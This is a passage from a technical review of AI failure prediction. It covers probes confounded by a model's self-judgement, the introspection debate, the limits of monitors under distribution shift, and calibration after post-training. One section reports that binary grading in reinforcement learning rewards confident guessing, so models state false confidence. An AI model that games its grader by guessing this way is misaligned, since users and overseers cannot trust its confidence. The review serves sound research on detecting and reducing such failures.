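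Part of this contrast follows from how Cheang and colleagues defined associated errors. They selected errors that depended on the person's name as strongly as right answers do, so some internal resemblance to right answers was bound to appear. They acknowledge this for the attention results, but they also found the resemblance in measurements they hadn't used to sort the errors, such as the strength of the internal states at the name itself. More importantly, associated errors are common, making up 16% of Llama's errors overall and about 29% of its errors on the most famous people, compared with about 1% on the least famous.

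Training a model to decline had the same weakness. Llama trained to refuse on unassociated errors refused 82% of new prompts of that kind, but it refused 28% of the prompts that led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly, so it treated associated errors much like correct answers. Training on associated errors instead raised refusals on them to only 33%.

A signal that tracks recall would therefore catch many invented answers about obscure people but miss false associations about famous people, whom users are more likely to ask about. Cheang and colleagues recommend checking answers against outside sources. They tested only two small models on short factual prompts, and they did not test the models' stated confidence.

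### The model's own opinion

A probe might also detect whether the model would endorse its answer, as Kumaran and colleagues' probe did for Gemma. A probe trained on correctness could pick up this signal by accident, because models endorse right answers more often than wrong ones.

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated a model's opinion of an answer from the answer's correctness by finding cases where the two conflict. The study tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems and on questions about which actor played a character in a film. Each model answered every question eight times. Lu kept questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, picked one of each, and asked the model whether it believed each answer was correct. Lu kept a pair only if the model gave "yes" a probability of at least 70% or at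 most 30% for both answers.

This gives four cells:

| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | A | B |
| Answer is wrong | C | D |

If a model answers that 14 × 14 is 197 and then gives an 86% probability to "yes, that is correct", the answer belongs in cell C.

Comparing cells B and C can show whether a probe tracks correctness or the model's opinion. A probe that tracks correctness should score the right but rejected answers in B above the wrong but endorsed ones in C, while a probe that tracks opinion should do the reverse. Comparing A and D cannot separate the two, because either probe should score the right and endorsed answers in A above the wrong and rejected ones in D. Lu recorded the internal states at the last token of the answer, before asking for the model's opinion, so the probes could not pick up the opinion from the model's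 reply.

Lu's probes used differences between average internal states, as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' did. With μ for the average state in each cell, the directions are

opinion = ½[(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)]

correctness = ½[(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)]

The first averages the effect of endorsement over right and wrong answers, and the second averages the effect of being right over endorsed and rejected ones. Their sum is μ_A − μ_D, the direction a probe would find if trained only on cases where correctness and opinion agree.

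Suppose a state has two numbers, the first reflecting correctness and the second, more strongly, the model's opinion. The cell averages are A = (1, 2), B = (1, −2), C = (−1, 2) and D = (−1, −2), so μ_A − μ_D is (2, 4). A probe that takes the dot product of each state with this direction scores A at 10, D at −10, B at 2 − 8 = −6 and C at −2 + 8 = 6. It therefore scores the wrong answer higher whenever the model favors that answer, although it would appear to detect errors very well if tested only on A and D.

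The real models behaved similarly. Lu trained a probe only on correctness labels, using all the retained answers of one kind, and tested it on conflicts of the other kind. In all eight tests, the probe ranked the wrong, endorsed answers above the right, rejected ones, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.87 for that reversed order.

Lu then tested the two separate directions in the same way. The table shows, for conflict cases only, how well the opinion direction ranked endorsed answers above rejected ones and how well the correctness direction ranked right answers above wrong ones.

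| Model | Fitted on → tested on | Opinion direction | Correctness direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Mathematics → films | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Films → mathematics | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics → films | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Films → mathematics | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Mathematics → films | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Films → mathematics | 0.78 | 0.22 |
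| OLMo 3 7B | Mathematics → films | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Films → mathematics | 0.78 | 0.44 |

The opinion direction transferred every time, but the correctness direction always scored below 0.5, so it tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. The model endorsed the wrong answers in these cases, so even the direction designed to isolate correctness tracked the model's opinion. The pattern held when Lu adjusted for the answer's probability and length. It also appeared on MMLU and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, without any fitting on those questions.

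Changing the subject does not fully explain the failure, because the correctness direction beat chance in only one of eight cases (Llama on mathematics) even when Lu tested it on new questions of the same kind. This result is hard to reconcile with that of Orgad and colleagues, whose probe sometimes picked the right answer when Mistral usually gave a wrong one. Their probe was a classifier fitted to a particular task, and it may have used information that a difference of averages misses. Lu did not test task-specific or nonlinear probes.

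The sample was also highly selective, with only confident judgements and only questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. For OLMo, 362 of 5,549 mathematics problems qualified. The results therefore don't show how often correctness and opinion conflict in ordinary use. Larger models may also behave differently.

A probe that tracks only the model's opinion of its answers would miss confident errors. Of the 2,307 wrong mathematics answers retained from Qwen 2.5 7B, the model endorsed 1,719, so a probe that read its opinion perfectly would flag only the other 588, or about a quarter. It would also flag 168 right answers that the model did not endorse. Developers can check for this problem by testing a probe separately on the answers that the model endorses, where its opinion cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

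### Do models have privileged access to their own states?

The disagreement test is part of a wider dispute about privileged access, which is information about itself that a model can use but an outside observer cannot get from its behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) argue that some models have it. They trained Llama 3.1 70B to answer hypothetical questions about itself, such as what the second character of its reply to a prompt would be, without writing the reply first. They also trained GPT-4o on the same records of Llama's behaviour. On new kinds of prompt, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. When they swapped the roles, GPT-4o scored 49.4% and Llama 36.6%, so the advantage did not come from one model being more capable.

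More data did not close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. Binder and colleagues then changed how GPT-4o answered ordinary prompts, without retraining it on questions about itself. Its self-predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

"Looking Inward" suggests that the models simulate themselves by working out the reply internally and then reading off the requested property. This would explain why they failed on long replies, such as when predicting the tone of a film review they would write. Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether Llama would change an answer when challenged, scoring 74.5% to GPT-4o's 76.5%.

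Self-simulation gives a model limited help with predicting failure. A model that internally arrives at "Chicago" can work out that the second letter of its answer is "h", but whether Chicago is right depends on a fact about the world. The probability the model gives to the simulated answer may be a clue, but that probability is high when the model has learned a false association.

Critics have questioned both the evidence and its interpretation. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that two models with different training may each predict themselves better simply because they differ. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) supports the other side. It found that outside models predicted a model's behaviour better when given that model's explanation of its own answer than when given an explanation by a model from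 another family that had given the same answer, even when the other explainer was stronger.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that self-simulation involves privileged access, but they argue that introspection also requires the report to come from a representation of the model's own processing. A model can simulate a reply and read off a letter using only ordinary processing.

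Singh and colleagues then re-examined two other kinds of experiment. In one, from earlier research, Llama 3.1 8B was given example sentences with labels calculated from its internal states, and it learned to predict the labels of new sentences. They found that simple classifiers did as well using only the numbers that represent the input words before the first layer. The model could therefore have succeeded without access to its later states.

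In the other, researchers add the pattern for a concept to a model's internal states and ask whether the model detects an injected thought. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the internal states alone and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had detected many real injections, often reported injections in these trials too. They also failed to tell the two cases apart when given both as options. The models may have detected only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, but they do not conclude that models lack it.

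In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal states at one of nine sentences and asked it which sentence had been altered. The finished base version of OLMo 3 32B was right 89.6% of the time under the best settings, while a linear probe reached 99.1%. Even in an untrained network, a probe found the altered sentence 37% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. A model could therefore pass this test by using an easily detected trace of the alteration, without broader access to its own processing.

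Developers can read a signal that the model cannot report, so failure prediction doesn't depend on introspection in Singh and colleagues' strict sense. Early in OLMo's training, Rubin and colleagues' probe found the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were no better than guessing.

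## Failure prediction on unfamiliar inputs

Probes, monitors and confidence thresholds all depend on past cases with known answers. Those cases may be little help in predicting failures on new inputs of a different kind, which limits what any failure predictor can do.

### Two worlds with the same evidence

Suppose a classifier has learned to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones on one continent. It then labels photographs of 100 mushrooms from another continent, where the species are new to it. Imagine two worlds in which the training mushrooms, their labels and the 100 new photographs are the same, but each new mushroom is edible in one world and poisonous in the other. Every label the classifier gets right in the first world is then wrong in the second.

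A failure predictor has only the past data and the new photographs, so it gives the same 100 scores in both worlds. If its AUROC is A in the first world, it is 1 − A in the second, because the successes and failures are swapped. A predictor that reaches 0.9 in one world therefore gets 0.1 in the other, and none can exceed 0.5 in both. The Brier score has a similar limit. If the predictor assigns an answer a probability c of being right, the penalty is (1 − c)² in one world and c² in the other. The average of the two is smallest when c is 0.5, where it equals 0.25, so in at least one world the predictor does no better than stating 50% every time.

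Reading the classifier's internal states doesn't help. The classifier has the same training data and inputs in both worlds, so its internal states are the same too.

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) proved that estimating a classifier's overall accuracy on new, unlabelled inputs is, in general, as hard as finding the best possible classifier for those inputs. Every estimation method therefore relies on assumptions about how the inputs have changed, whether or not its designers state them.

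Some assumptions are reasonable. For example, we can assume that blurring a photograph of an edible mushroom doesn't change the right answer. More generally, past data remain useful if the rule that links inputs to answers is unchanged and the new inputs are a different mixture of familiar kinds. Suppose a scan reader makes errors on 2% of adults and 12% of children. If 10% of past patients were children, its overall error rate was 3%. At a clinic where 60% of patients are children, the rate should be 8%. We couldn't calculate this if the past data included no children.

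Garg and colleagues also proposed a practical method, which assumes that a classifier's confidence falls along with its accuracy. If the classifier was right on 90% of past cases, the method finds the confidence level that 90% of those cases exceeded. If only 70% of the new inputs exceed that level, the estimated accuracy is 70%. In tests with corrupted images, new subpopulations and other shifts, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method would fail on a shift that lowers accuracy but leaves confidence high.

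Conformal prediction loses its guarantee for a similar reason. Its proof assumes that a new case's strangeness score is equally likely to fall at any rank among the scores of past cases. If the new inputs are harder, their scores tend to rank near the top. For example, 40% of new cases might exceed a threshold that only 10% of past cases exceeded. The prediction set would then omit the true label 40% of the time.

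### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

Inputs can be unfamiliar in several ways, which affect a failure predictor differently.

| Kind of shift | Example | Effect on the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted input | A wildlife photograph taken through a dirty lens | Unchanged, but harder to recognise |
| New subtype | A breed of dog missing from the training images | Still on the classifier's list ("dog") |
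| New class | A tapir, when the list has no such label | Not on the list, so every answer is wrong |
| New task | Arithmetic, for a probe trained on trivia | Depends on a different kind of processing |

Many researchers try to detect unusual inputs, known as outliers, and present this as a way to catch errors. When inputs come from new classes, detecting outliers also detects errors, because the classifier gets every such input wrong. For the other shifts, the two tasks can differ widely. Suppose a classifier gets 40 of 800 familiar images wrong and 60 of 200 blurred images wrong. A perfect outlier detector flags exactly the 200 blurred images, so it catches 60 of the 100 errors and raises 140 false alarms. Its AUROC is 1 for finding blurred images but 0.72 for finding errors.

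Jaeger and colleagues write that "outlier" has no clear definition for corrupted images and new subtypes, because someone has to decide, for example, how much blur makes an image an outlier. An error is easier to define. They argue that researchers who want to catch a classifier's errors should test how well their methods detect those errors.

### FD-Shifts

Jaeger and colleagues built a benchmark, FD-Shifts, to test failure prediction on unfamiliar inputs. Four groups of researchers had been working on detecting errors, detecting outliers, abstaining and estimating uncertainty, mostly without comparing their methods. FD-Shifts tested methods from all four groups on the same six image datasets, which included animals photographed by automatic cameras, tissue samples and house numbers. The unfamiliar inputs included images corrupted in 15 ways at five strengths, new subtypes of known classes,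 and new classes, some similar to the known ones and some unrelated.

The main measure was the error rate among released answers, averaged over all thresholds. It reflects both the classifier's accuracy and the ranking of its answers, which matters because some methods change the classifier itself. One method, ConfidNet, trains an extra network to estimate the probability of the true label. On two common sets of photographs, ConfidNet had a better AUROC than the softmax score averaged over Monte Carlo dropout runs. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, so the dropout method let through fewer errors overall.

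No method beat the plain softmax score across the whole range of shifts. The next table compares that score with the Mahalanobis distance, the measure of unusual internal states that VLA-FAIL uses for robots. The classifier was a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100. The figures are average error rates, so lower is better. They can be compared within a row but not between rows, because each row uses different test images.

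| Test images | Softmax score | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Corrupted | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New subtypes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| New classes, similar photographs | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes, house numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

Outlier methods such as this one had an advantage mainly on new classes, where it was usually small. They had none on corrupted images or new subtypes. Methods that train an extra component did not generalize well to harder images. On the animal photographs, ConfidNet's average error rate was 14.3% even without a shift, compared with 6.2% for the softmax score.

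Earlier comparisons may also have underrated the softmax score because of rounding. An accurate classifier produces many probabilities so close to 1 that the usual 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to exactly 1, and they can no longer be ranked. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit numbers raised the softmax score's AUROC from 0.86 to 0.95.

The softmax score was the best method overall, but it performed poorly on some shifts. With a smaller network used to detect cancer in tissue images, its average error rate rose from 1.0% on familiar images to 14.3% on shifted ones. The rise came partly from the classifier making more mistakes and partly from the score ranking predictions by confidence less accurately.

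*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) found that margin scores did better than softmax. These scores use the raw logits to measure the top label's lead over the next one. Temperature scaling, which multiplies every logit by the same number, can change how softmax scores rank inputs, but it can't change how the gaps between the top two logits rank them. On a range of classifiers and datasets, the margin scores were more reliable than existing scores that need no extra training, including under moderate shifts. FD-Shifts had not tested margin scores, so its result doesn't show that softmax is the best possible choice.

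### Satellite images under cloud

In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues tested confidence scores on satellite and aerial images. They took 16 image encoders, which convert an image into a list of numbers, and trained a simple classifier on each one's output. Eight encoders were trained on satellite or aerial images, seven were trained on ordinary photographs, and one was a baseline with no training. The researchers then added synthetic cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the images at five levels. At the highest level of cloud, the whole image was covered.

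On clear images, withholding the 10% of answers with the lowest confidence improved accuracy on the rest. As the corruption grew stronger, this improvement shrank to zero, and for a few encoders accuracy became slightly lower than if no answers had been withheld.

This decline is partly arithmetic, because the possible gain shrinks as accuracy falls. If accuracy is a and the system withholds 10% of its answers, even a perfect ranking can raise accuracy only to a/0.9, a gain of a/9. The table therefore also shows the average gap from the best possible selective accuracy, the same measure Rabanser and Papernot used. The last column shows the gap that a random ranking would leave, calculated from the average accuracy with the formula −a ln a.

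| Condition | Average accuracy | Largest possible gain | Average gap | Gap if random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84% | 9.3 points | 0.038 | 0.15 |
| Strongest motion blur | 47% | 5.2 points | 0.148 | 0.35 |
| Cloud, level 3 | 34% | 3.8 points | 0.187 | 0.37 |
| Cloud, level 5 | 15% | 1.7 points | 0.201 | 0.28 |

The gap grew from about a quarter of the random level on clear images to about half at cloud level 3 and 70% at level 5. These shares are rough because they use accuracies averaged over encoders and datasets. They suggest that confidence on cloudy images still carried some information about which answers were wrong, but much less than on clear images.

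A classifier that is right 15% of the time should withhold nearly all its answers, so its confidence needs to fall on all inputs. At cloud level 5, the confidence of the 16 encoders had not fallen nearly enough. Their calibration errors ranged from 0.32 to 0.82, almost entirely because of overconfidence. An operator who had set a confidence threshold on clear images would probably have released many wrong answers.

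The usual corrections for overconfidence helped little. Lehmann and colleagues fitted temperature scaling on clear images, as a developer would have to do in practice. At cloud level 3, the scaling changed the average calibration error of the encoders trained on satellite or aerial images from 0.400 to 0.403. Ensembles helped somewhat, though they made calibration worse for at least one encoder under the heaviest cloud. Replacing the simple classifier with a Gaussian process, a method that estimates its own uncertainty, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled the calibration error on clear images.

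When images deteriorated, encoders trained on satellite or aerial images became more overconfident than those trained on ordinary photographs, and their internal states changed less. This may explain the overconfidence, because a classifier that takes the internal state as input is unlikely to become much less confident if cloud hardly changes that state. The evidence for this explanation is only a correlation, and one encoder, Panopticon, had stable internal states but was the least prone to confident errors. The corruptions were also artificial, and the researchers didn't retrain the encoders. Doing so might change the results.

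### Probes on new tasks

For a language model, an unfamiliar input is often a new kind of task. Azaria and Mitchell's probe worked on topics it had not seen, but all its training and test sentences were simple factual claims. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, tested larger changes by training a logistic-regression probe on each of seven question sets and testing it on the other six. Each probe predicted whether a model's answers were right, and the sets covered general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. The main results are for Qwen 2.5 7B, and results for two other small models were similar.

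Probes transferred fairly well between similar tasks, such as different sets of general-knowledge questions. Between most other pairs, AUROC dropped substantially. To find out why, the researchers compared the probes' weights using cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where u and v are the lists of weights. A value of 1 means that two probes read the same direction in the model's internal states, and 0 means that the directions are at right angles, or orthogonal. Most pairs scored below 0.5. The two most similar sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, scored above 0.7. When the researchers forced the probes to use as few of the 3,584 internal values as possible, most pairs had less than 15% of those values in common.

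"Orthogonal" overstates the result a little. Two random directions in a space of 3,584 values would typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so two directions with a similarity of 0.3 still overlap. Low similarity also doesn't prove that a probe will fail on another task. If two internal values both indicate correctness, one probe might use only the first and another only the second. Their directions would be orthogonal, but each probe would work on the other's task. Across the pairs, similarity accounted for about 35% of the variation in how much AUROC was lost. The direct tests of transfer are therefore stronger evidence than the angles.

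Azizian and colleagues also tested whether a cautious threshold could make up for a poor ranking. They trained probes on six tasks, set a threshold meant to accept at most 30% of wrong answers, and applied it to the seventh.

| Threshold | Wrong answers accepted, average | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile | Right answers accepted, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Conformal | 25% | 47% | 56% |
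| Conformal, designed for new tasks | 9% | 23% | 24% |

The ordinary conformal threshold met the target on average, but in a fifth of the tests it accepted 47% or more of the wrong answers. The version designed for new tasks usually stayed under the limit, but it rejected three-quarters of the right answers. If half of 1,000 answers were right, this version would, at its average rates, accept 120 right answers and 45 wrong ones.

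Lu's correctness directions performed even worse when transferred between mathematics and films, but only on the hard cases in which the model's assessment was wrong.

### Odd wording and harder problems

A probe may fail on a new input because it learned the wrong pattern, or because the model's internal states no longer separate correct from incorrect answers. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested the second possibility by altering a set of true and false statements and training new probes on each altered version. They added typos or stray punctuation, rearranged the words in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translated the statements into French and Spanish. They measured how unusual the text was by its perplexity, which is higher when the tokens are harder for a model to predict.

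Probes on Llama 3.1 8B had AUROCs of at least 0.96 on the original simple statements. AUROC fell as the text became more unusual, even though the new probes had trained on text altered in the same way. The decline appeared across ten models from four families and was just as strong for questions the model had answered correctly in their original form. Translating the statements lowered AUROC without making the text less predictable. Negating them did little to lower AUROC for the more flexible of the two kinds of probe.

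These alterations are mostly artificial, and Haller and colleagues did not test natural paraphrases. Heavy typos can make a statement hard to understand, and machine translation can change its meaning, so fragile knowledge may not explain all of the decline. Even so, the results suggest that retraining a probe on unusual text will not always restore its accuracy.

Difficulty has a similar effect. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) kept the subject the same and varied the number of steps needed to check a statement. The simplest statements were like "The city of Paris is in France". Harder ones negated a fact, joined two facts or required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. They also used sums with one, two or three operations.

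In the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on the simplest statements also worked on negated and joined ones, but they did much worse on counting over five cities. A probe trained on counting over two cities also did poorly on the five-city task, with an AUROC of 0.57 compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on that task itself. With two cities, the model can check each fact separately and doesn't need to count. In arithmetic, a probe trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three.

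The choice of layer and the wording of the prompt also affected transfer. At layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on plain statements had an AUROC close to 0 on negated ones, ranking nearly every false statement above every true one, because it had learned a pattern that "not" reverses. Adding the question "Is the following correct?" to the prompt changed the probes' directions, so a probe trained without the question could do much worse when it was included. A developer who changes a prompt may therefore need to test the probe again. Harder statements were also longer, so Poulis and colleagues could not fully separate the effects of difficulty and length.

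### Why some probes transfer

Other researchers have found that probes transfer well to unfamiliar inputs. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on negated and combined statements, multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and trivia. Transfer to negated statements worked better in stronger models. It failed on all six topics for Llama 2 7B and succeeded on all six for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. On MMLU, probes trained on the simple statements generally did better than probes trained on MMLU itself.

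Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of success. Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, whereas Azizian and colleagues compared each transferred probe with one trained on the new task. A transferred probe that scores 0.65 where one trained on the new task scores 0.85 would pass the first test and do badly on the second.

Bao and colleagues used a probe to filter Llama 3.1 8B's answers to trivia questions, a task the probe had not been trained on. The model gave 20 answers to each question, and 55.3% of them were right. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were right. It therefore rejected about 35% of the wrong answers and about 7% of the right ones.

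In the MMLU test, the researchers picked the wrong answers at random from the other options instead of using the model's own errors. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma detected planted errors more easily than its own, so the MMLU test was probably easier than predicting real failures. Haller and Poulis and their colleagues also tested their probes on supplied statements, not the model's own answers.

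Most of the remaining difference comes from the tasks. Simple statements and trivia both depend mainly on recalling facts, and Azizian and colleagues also found good transfer among factual questions. Probes tend to fail when moved from recall to calculation, counting or a specialised subject. Kadavath and colleagues' trivia-trained estimates had the same weakness, and SAFE's AUROC on a real robot fell sharply when the tasks were varied and new.

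### More varied training

Training a failure predictor on more kinds of input may not be enough to make it work on unfamiliar ones. Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six of seven tasks at a time, and these did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that task. No weighted combination of six separate probes matched that probe, and a more complex predictor with 16 small networks did no better than a simple one. When they included the seventh task in training, a single probe came close to the specially trained ones on every task. The model's internal states therefore contained the information needed to predict failure on the seventh task, but training on the other six did not produce a probe that could find it.

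Six tasks may be too few. Poulis and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues in which transfer improved once probes were trained on more than 40 datasets. A larger collection makes a new task more likely to resemble one from training, but doesn't guarantee it.

If developers can guess how conditions will change, they can create examples of the new conditions in advance. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) did this in *SAFECAST* for SAFE, the robot monitor that reads a model's internal states. They added distracting objects to scenes and reworded instructions without changing the task, then reran the robot's model on these altered cases, called contrast sets. They used the contrast sets to train the monitor and to set its alarm threshold.

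Contrast sets also produce more failures to learn from. In simulation, the model π0 failed in 16 of 452 ordinary training runs (4%) and 15 of 87 altered ones (17%).

The next table shows F1 scores, averaged over nine alarm thresholds, in tests with further shifts. F1 combines the share of alarms that are real (P) and the share of failures caught (R) as 2PR/(P + R), and a higher score is better. The last column gives the scores for a monitor that raises an alarm on every run.

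| Setting | SAFE | SAFECAST | Alarm on every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| π0, real robot | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE in every setting, most of all with π0 on the real robot. But there its F1 score, averaged over nine thresholds, was still lower than that of a monitor that always raises the alarm. F1 favours constant alarms when most runs fail, as they did here, and the average includes thresholds that an operator would not choose. Still, the comparison suggests that SAFECAST missed many failures at typical settings. The SAFECAST paper also reports larger areas under the ROC curve, but it calculates them from the nine thresholds alone, so they are not comparable with ordinary AUROCs.

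Changing both the scene and the instruction worked better than changing either alone, but the benefit depends on guessing the right changes. Rajaprakash and colleagues warn that performance may still fall under conditions the contrast sets don't cover, and that the method doesn't restore the conformal guarantee.

### Shift detectors and fresh labels

A separate shift detector doesn't need examples of the new conditions. It can measure how far the model's internal state for an input lies from its internal states for the training data, and the system can abstain when the distance is large. Lehmann and colleagues suggest this for satellite images because their encoders' internal states changed under corruption even when confidence stayed high. They have not tested whether it would catch the errors. In FD-Shifts, a distance of this kind did worse than the softmax score on corrupted images, so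 it should probably be added to the confidence score rather than replace it.

The two-worlds argument also limits this remedy. A detector can show that the 100 mushrooms are unfamiliar, but not which labels are wrong. If the model abstains on all of them, it avoids every error but also withholds the labels it would have gotten right. That may be acceptable for mushrooms, where a mistake can kill, but abstaining on every unfamiliar input would make a general-purpose robot or chatbot much less useful.

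Fresh labels avoid the problem because they differ between the two worlds. If an expert identifies some of the new mushrooms, the results show which world the classifier is in. Developers can also use the labels to test the failure predictor, reset its threshold or retrain it. Conformal thresholds recalculated from these labels are valid as long as inputs keep coming from the same source as the newly labelled cases.

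A small number of labels may be enough. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained useful question-only probes on 160 trivia questions. Rajaprakash and colleagues trained a monitor entirely in simulation, then set its threshold using a few altered runs on a real robot. It detected failures better than a monitor that used only the small set of real runs for both training and setting the threshold.

Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. If a person grades 100 answers and finds 70 right, the true accuracy could plausibly be from 60% to 78%. An AUROC of 0.75 measured on the same answers could be off by about 0.1 in either direction. The sample also has to be random. If people check only the answers that the failure predictor flags, they will find its false alarms but not the confident errors it missed.

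## How training changes a model's signs of failure

A failure predictor can stop working even when the inputs stay the same, because further training changes the model whose signals it uses. After a language model has learned to predict text, its developers turn it into an assistant and improve its answers in a second stage called post-training. Much of this stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be another language model or a program that checks answers. If it gives high scores to confident guesses, the model will tend to make more of them.

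### Why guessing pays

Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a chance p of being right scores p on average by answering and 0 by abstaining, so guessing is better whenever p is above 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this kind of grading is why models still give confident false answers after post-training. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

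"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers as either right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. Suppose two models each know the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The model that always guesses will score about 640, while the one that abstains when it doesn't know will score 600. Developers who choose models by these scores will prefer the one that guesses.

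A penalty for wrong answers can reverse this. Let a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence level between 0 and 1. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 75% the penalty is 3 points, and for 90% it is 9. With a 3-point penalty, the guesser in the example scores 640 − 3 × 360 = −440, while the other model still scores 600. This is Chow's rule turned into a marking scheme, and the net score for AA-Omniscience is the case where t is 50%.

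Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the threshold in the question, because the right level of caution depends on the penalty. Testers could then raise the threshold and check whether the model abstains more often. They also want existing benchmarks to adopt the penalty, because adding one more specialised test of false answers would do little while many other tests reward guessing.

The argument that scoring rewards guessing doesn't establish how much of a model's guessing the scoring causes. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75% of models' wrong answers contained no expression of doubt. Answers that did express doubt were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for the rest, but expressed doubt was only a weak way to tell right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.56). When a question left out necessary information, only 27 of 471 attempted answers mentioned the gap or stated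 an assumption. An incentive to guess would produce these results, but they don't isolate the effect of training.

### Calibration before and after post-training

Learning to predict text tends to make a model's probabilities well calibrated. The model's penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the text that came next. If the model gives 80% probability to continuations that are correct only 60% of the time, lowering those probabilities reduces the average penalty, so training tends to close the gap. Rewarding a model for right answers does not correct its probabilities in this way.

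According to OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, before reinforcement learning the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right. They matched less well afterwards. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral 7B: the original model, one trained to imitate example answers, and one trained further on people's or models' preferences between pairs of answers. The preference-trained version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. Unlike the training used for the other two, preference training does not reward accurate probabilities.

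Newer experiments measure stated confidence instead. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 7B to reason about questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On six other sets of questions, calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46 while accuracy barely changed. On HotpotQA, calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37, which reflected higher accuracy rather than better self-knowledge. Accuracy had risen to 63%, and the calibration error and Brier score both equaled the 37% error rate, exactly as they would if the model had stated 100% confidence in every answer. The AUROC was 0.50, meaning that the model's stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

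Qwen's stated confidence was already poor before reinforcement learning, so that training did not create this overconfidence. Pretraining calibrates the probabilities of words, but a model with well-calibrated probabilities for its answers may still write "95%" after nearly all of them. Wang, Luo and colleagues sampled mathematics answers from three recent models, Qwen3 8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B. All three stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than one in twenty responses, and they mostly stated high confidence even when their answers were wrong.

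### Rewards for honest confidence

Developers can instead reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. Let q be the model's true chance of being right and p the confidence it states. Suppose the reward is 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. The average reward is

q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2pq − p² = q² − (p − q)²

The last term penalizes misstated confidence and is zero only when p equals q. A model that states its actual chance of being right therefore receives q² on average. If that chance is 70%, the model averages 0.49 by stating 70%, but only 0.40 by stating 100%. Greater accuracy still increases the reward, since a model that has an 80% chance of being right and states 80% averages 0.64.

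Damani and colleagues call their version of this method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Their reward is 1 for a right answer, or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error that the Brier score averages. The two forms are identical, since 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p². They prove that the model maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right.

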